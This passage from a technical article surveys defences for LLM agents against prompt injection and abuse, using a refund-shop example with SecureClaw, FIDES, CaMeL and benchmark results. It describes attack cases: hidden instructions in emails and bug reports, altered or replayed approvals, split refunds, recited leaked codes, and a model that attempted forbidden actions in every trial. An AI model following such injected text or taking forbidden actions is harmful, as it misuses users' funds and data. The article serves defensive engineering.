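The engine signs a log entry for each decision. It doesn't use a model, so the same call, passport and policy always produce the same decision. In Uchibeke's measurements, the hosted engine took a median of 53 milliseconds, excluding network latency.

The specification's sample refund policy requires an amount, a currency and a reason code. It denies a refund if the amount is over the limit, or if the currency or reason isn't on the permitted list. Suppose a customer asks for $400 for a lamp they never bought, and the model requests the refund with the reason "damaged". The engine allows the refund because the agent's passport is active and covers refunds, the amount is under the $500 limit, and "damaged" is a permitted reason.

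The sample policy doesn't mention an order or a customer. The passport establishes what the agent may do, just as Tymshare's licence established what the compiler could write to. Neither establishes what the person using the program may do. To check that the order belongs to the customer, the shop's software would have to add the logged-in customer and the order's owner to each request, and the policy would need a rule comparing them.

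The engine also judges each call separately. Someone who wants $2,000 can request four refunds of $500, and each one passes. Uchibeke says a draft of the next version keeps running totals to catch this. The reference software also lacked the human approval in step 6 when he published the paper in March 2026, so developers had to build it themselves.

The engine can stop a call only if the framework calls the engine and enforces its decision. Uchibeke lists a LangChain callback, a function that runs when a tool starts, as one way to connect the engine. Mellafe Zuvic found that a callback's return value can't stop a tool call in LangChain. The connecting software would have to stop the call some other way, such as by raising an error.

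### Binding an approval to one request

An attacker who controls the runtime might change a request after it has been approved, for example by getting approval for an $80 refund and then sending the payment company a request for $500. SecureClaw, which also replaces documents with reference IDs, prevents this with a protocol called PREVIEW-COMMIT. Only a component called the executor can reach the payment company, and it carries out only the exact request that the policy engine approved.

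Suppose a customer has logged in and asks for an $80 refund on order 5520, which a supervisor has already approved in the order record. The protocol would work like this:

1. The model proposes a refund of $80 on order 5520.
2. The gateway, which is trusted software, adds the customer's account number and session from the login record. It also adds the card that will receive the money and the current version of the order record.
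3. The gateway writes all these fields in a fixed form, so that the same request always produces the same text, and computes a digest from that text.
4. The policy engine checks the request against the shop's rule. Its approval includes the digest, the time and an action number, and carries a cryptographic tag that the runtime can't forge.
5. The executor computes the digest again from the request it has received. It checks the tag, compares the digests, and makes sure that the approval is recent and that nobody has used its action number before. If every check succeeds, it pays the refund.

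Ma and Schmid write the request as ρ = (intent, caller, session, inputs, context). The digest is

h = HMAC-SHA256(secret key, Canon(ρ))

where Canon puts the request in its fixed form. HMAC-SHA256 is the function that can also generate SecureClaw's reference IDs. Changing $80 to $500 changes the text and therefore the digest, and the runtime doesn't have the key it would need to compute a matching one.

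The table shows how the protocol would handle several attempts to obtain a refund.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Raise the amount after approval | The digests differ, so the executor rejects the request |
| Use the same approval twice | The executor finds that the action number has already been used |
| Use an approval in another customer's session | The caller and session are different, so the digests differ |
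| Claim in the chat that a supervisor has approved | The policy engine finds no approval in the order record |
| Ask for a refund on another customer's order | Fails only if the policy compares the order's owner with the caller |
| Recite a leaked supervisor's code | Succeeds if the policy still accepts any valid code |
| Convince the supervisor that a working lamp is broken | Succeeds |

In the last three rows, the protocol works correctly whatever the outcome, because it guarantees only that the shop pays what the policy approved. If the shop keeps its original rule, a customer with a leaked code gets an approval tied to their exact request, and the executor makes the payment.

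Ma and Schmid prove a bound on the chance that an attacker gets the executor to accept an unapproved, altered or reused request. It is at most the chance of forging the tag plus the chance that two different requests share a digest. The second term is tiny. If a shop processed a billion requests and the digests behaved like random 256-bit numbers, it would be about

(10⁹)² / (2 × 2²⁵⁶) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶⁰

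Ordinary engineering mistakes are much more likely to break the protocol, and the proof assumes there are none. The request must include every field that affects the payment. If it included the order but not the card, someone could change the card on file between approval and payment and redirect the money without changing the digest. Every payment must also go through the executor, because a forgotten second route to the payment company would bypass all of these checks.

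### SecureClaw's experiments

Ma and Schmid compared SecureClaw with an undefended agent and three other defences. IPIGuard and DRIFT try to keep injected instructions from steering the agent's plan, while Faramesh checks actions before they run. All the agents in the main comparison used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

The comparison used three benchmarks. AgentDojo has 629 attacked tasks and 97 benign ones in banking, messaging, travel and office work. AgentLeak contributed 496 attacked tasks, in which private data counts as leaked if it appears in the final answer, in messages between agents or in shared memory. Agent Security Bench (ASB) contributed 2,000 tasks with injected instructions.

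| System | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo benign tasks completed | AgentLeak attacked tasks with a leak | ASB attacks that succeeded | ASB tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.48% | 70.10% | 93.95% | 91.65% | 0.85% |
| IPIGuard | 15.26% | 64.95% | 78.63% | 99.60% | 22.05% |
| DRIFT | 2.38% | 59.79% | 72.18% | 87.75% | 0.45% |
| Faramesh | 22.89% | 60.82% | 93.95% | 0.00% | 3.70% |
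| SecureClaw | 0.64% | 60.82% | 3.23% | 0.00% | 88.90% |

SecureClaw reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 31.48% to 0.64% and leakage on AgentLeak from 93.95% to 3.23%. Faramesh stopped every ASB attack, but its leakage was the same as with no defence. By the time Faramesh checks an action, the model has already read the private data and may have passed it to another agent.

Of 97 benign AgentDojo tasks, the undefended agent completed 68 and SecureClaw completed 59. But when the tasks included attacks, SecureClaw completed more of them, 56.60% compared with 47.22%, presumably because fewer attacks diverted the agent.

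Some of SecureClaw's completed tasks depended on software that replaced reference IDs with real values before tools ran and before the benchmark scored the answers. In a separate set of runs, the agent completed 55 benign tasks with this replacement and 45 without it. An organisation that adopted reference IDs but neglected the software that resolves them could lose considerably more than nine tasks in 97.

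Ma and Schmid removed SecureClaw's two main parts, separately and together, to find out which part prevented the leaks. They ran each version on 24 attacked and 24 benign AgentLeak tasks.

| Version | Leaks between agents, attacked tasks | Leaks into shared memory, attacked tasks | Leaks in benign tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Without the executor's checks | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
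| Without reference IDs | 5 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Without either | 6 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 4 of 24 |

The reference IDs prevented the leaks, and the executor's checks had no visible effect on leakage. Each group had only 24 tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the pattern fits Faramesh's result.

In tests covering 29 scenarios, the executor rejected all 25 attacks, including changed recipients and expired or reused approvals, and accepted all four legitimate requests. In a smaller payment test, attackers tried to raise a $100 payment to $10,000, redirect a payment, forge an approval and replay an old one. All four attacks failed with the executor's checks on and succeeded with them off.

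Four AgentDojo attacks still succeeded against SecureClaw, and in each case the policy permitted the action. Three involved a person or account that the attacker had chosen, and the fourth changed the wrong item. The shop would have the same problem if its policy's only rule were that the agent may refund any customer up to $500. Of the 16 remaining AgentLeak cases, 15 leaked in the final answer and one in a message between agents.

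The comparison calls for caution because Ma and Schmid built SecureClaw and also wrote the policies that Faramesh enforced in these tests. A better policy might have improved Faramesh's 22.89% on AgentDojo. The choice of model also matters, because gpt-4o-mini attempted the forbidden action in every trial of Mellafe Zuvic's sweep, which leaves a defence plenty of room to show an improvement.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that every model it tested resisted all 105 of the AgentDojo attacks it used, even with policy enforcement switched off. A team using a current model may already have an attack success rate close to zero on these attacks, so it shouldn't expect a drop from 31% to under 1%.

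ASB gives better evidence that SecureClaw works with other models. Ma and Schmid repeated all 2,000 tasks on four more models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.7-Plus, and no attack succeeded. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 64.6% of tasks on GPT-5.6 Luna and 85.4% on Qwen3.7-Plus. SecureClaw completed between 83.6% and 94.2% of the tasks, depending on the model.

### Labelling data by its source

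Information-flow control labels data to restrict what an agent may do after reading it. *SPA* (2026) explains that confidentiality labels limit where data may go, and integrity labels limit what actions it may influence. Labels combine as they do in Garby and colleagues' language, so if only staff may read a note, only staff may read a text based on it.

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, applies these labels to everything an agent reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent summarising a user's email, where one message contains hidden instructions to send private mail to an attacker. FIDES labels that message as untrusted. While the message is in the context, a policy blocks the agent from sending email to an outside address, whether or not the model recognises the attack.

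In this simple version, a single untrusted message restricts everything the agent does afterwards. To avoid this, FIDES can store the message in a variable and show the main model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the message and answer in a fixed format, such as a date, to limit what an attacker can pass on.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Using GPT-4o, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement, and using OpenAI's o1, it completed 16% more. Both models are old now, but the gain came from hiding untrusted data so that it didn't block later steps, which should still help with newer models.

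Microsoft has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that reads a public bug report containing hidden instructions to publish a file of secrets. The agent is allowed to open the file, but this makes its context private, and FIDES then blocks the tool that posts public comments. The protection depends on developers labelling their data sources, because the framework treats any unlabelled tool result as trusted and public. If the refund shop forgot to label its staff notes, FIDES would let the agent quote them to anyone.

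FIDES can also block harmless actions. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) criticises it for treating any path from a source to an action as strong evidence that the source influenced the action. After an agent reads an untrusted message, FIDES may stop it from performing an unrelated task.

CaMeL separates planning from reading more strictly. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends it, describes how it works. One model turns the user's request into a program without seeing any untrusted content. A second model extracts values from that content. An interpreter runs the program, records restrictions on each value, and checks them before every tool call. In the refund shop, hidden text in an email could change a value that the second model extracts, such as an order number, but couldn't add a payment to the program.

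This design often prevents the agent from finishing its work. Ma and Schmid tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the same AgentDojo tasks as SecureClaw. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 benign tasks, compared with SecureClaw's 59. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) later found a similar trade-off on newly generated attacks. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5% with no defence to 2.5%, but its utility score was only 27.5%. PromptArmor, a competing defence, let through 7.5% of attacks with a utility score of 90%.

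This is difficult partly because CaMeL's planner has to write the code that handles a tool's result before the tool returns it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that developers needed to add a description of each tool's output to get reasonable performance. Each tool needs this only once, so CaMeL may suit a shop with a few well-documented functions better than an assistant that works with many unfamiliar websites.

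*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) combines this separation with warnings to the user. A trusted agent plans and holds the powerful tools, while an untrusted agent reads outside content with few or no tools. The trusted agent sees labels in place of that content. If it tries to use the content in a sensitive action or follow it as an instruction, the system asks the user for permission.

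No attack succeeded against the system on any of the four models, whereas between 39% and 81% of AgentDojo tasks were vulnerable without it. But in the main comparison, the agent completed only 61.86% of the AgentDojo tasks with the system, down from 81.44% without it. It also took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens. Most of the additional failures happened because the models handled the labels incorrectly, so better models might complete some of those tasks.

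### Why labels don't stop a recited code

All three systems protect an honest user from hostile content, but in the refund shop the user may be the attacker. Costa and colleagues assume that user messages are trusted, Kim and colleagues describe the user as the victim, and CaMeL builds its program from the user's request. If a customer types a supervisor's leaked code, all three designs treat it as part of a legitimate instruction and would not block the refund.

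Under its standard assumptions, FIDES treats system messages as public, so it doesn't protect a code in the system prompt either. The agent could fill in the code itself or repeat it to the customer without breaking a confidentiality rule.

Labelling customers' messages as untrusted would not remove the need for the per-call check. Every refund starts with a customer's message, so a refund function that rejected all untrusted input would reject every customer. To accept some of these requests, the shop would need a rule that compares the caller and the refund with its records, which is what the per-call check does.

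Labels would help more on Monday, when the agent disclosed the code, than on Tuesday, when the customer recited it. If the note is labelled staff-only and the shop's policy treats replies to customers as a restricted action, the system can stop the agent from quoting the note. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends adding labels on top of access control that gives each agent only the permissions it needs, which seems right for the shop.

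### One-time codes

Some shops will want to keep codes, perhaps because supervisors give approvals by telephone. They can make each code much less useful to anyone else by limiting what it can do. A code that works only once limits the loss to one refund. If the code also applies only to an $80 refund on order 5520, paid to the original card, the money goes to the rightful customer even if a stranger uses the code.

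This makes more work for the shop, because a supervisor has to issue a new code for every refund and replace it if the amount changes. Codes that expire quickly give a thief less time to use them, but they also inconvenience customers who don't respond at once.

The software needs to check a code and mark it as used in one step. If it marks the code later, two requests sent at the same moment could both succeed. A crash after the code is marked but before the payment is made can still leave an honest customer with a code that no longer works. An idempotency key can help, because the shop can send the payment again and the payment company will recognise a repeat.

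### Refusals that reveal little

The Open Agent Passport returns the reason for each denial, which the agent can pass on to the customer, for example by saying that the recipient isn't on the approved list. Like the refund function's detailed refusals, such a message reveals which condition failed.

SecureClaw's executor instead chooses from a fixed set of replies. Each contains a broad type of action, a reason code and a safe next step, such as saving a draft and asking for approval, but no protected data. Ma and Schmid found that the agent completed 86% of 50 ASB tasks when the replies suggested a next step and 70% when they didn't, and no attack succeeded in either case. On 30 tasks similar to AgentLeak's, the suggestions raised completion from 40.0% to 66.7%.

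The refund shop could tell every refused customer that staff will review the request, and record the detailed reason where only staff can see it. Staff would then have to review requests from customers who had simply mistyped an order number.

How much a refusal can safely reveal depends on the check behind it. Mellafe Zuvic gave ScopeGate's reasons for denial to an attacking model, which used them to plan its next attempt. Over 40 rounds, the model made 29 unauthorised requests, and none succeeded. This was a small test with only one model, but the result makes sense because knowing that an account isn't approved doesn't help an attacker get it approved. Detailed reasons are much more dangerous when the attacker can respond by guessing a code or lowering an amount.

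### Asking a person to confirm

For large or unusual refunds, the shop may want a supervisor to confirm the payment. The confirmation screen should show the customer, the order, the amount and the destination exactly as the executor will use them. If the model writes a summary for the supervisor instead, an attacker may be able to influence the summary. SecureClaw ties the confirmation to the same digest as the policy engine's approval, so a supervisor's confirmation of an $80 refund can't authorise a $500 one.

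The supervisor should answer in a staff system that the customer can't use. The screen also needs to show enough information for the supervisor to make an informed decision. Microsoft acknowledges that its approval prompts are coarse and is looking for better ways to explain why users have to approve something.

Frequent confirmation requests make people careless. Costa and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, and Kim and colleagues note that users may approve requests blindly for convenience. Their system still asked for confirmation 1.49 times per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 times for an agent that asked before every tool call.

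Neither Kim and colleagues nor Ma and Schmid measured how well people make these decisions. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as unsuccessful whenever their system displayed a warning, since the user might then refuse. Ma and Schmid's test software automatically gave any required confirmation, but only for requests the policy already allowed. A shop could test its supervisors by occasionally adding a refund with the wrong recipient and counting how many supervisors approve it.
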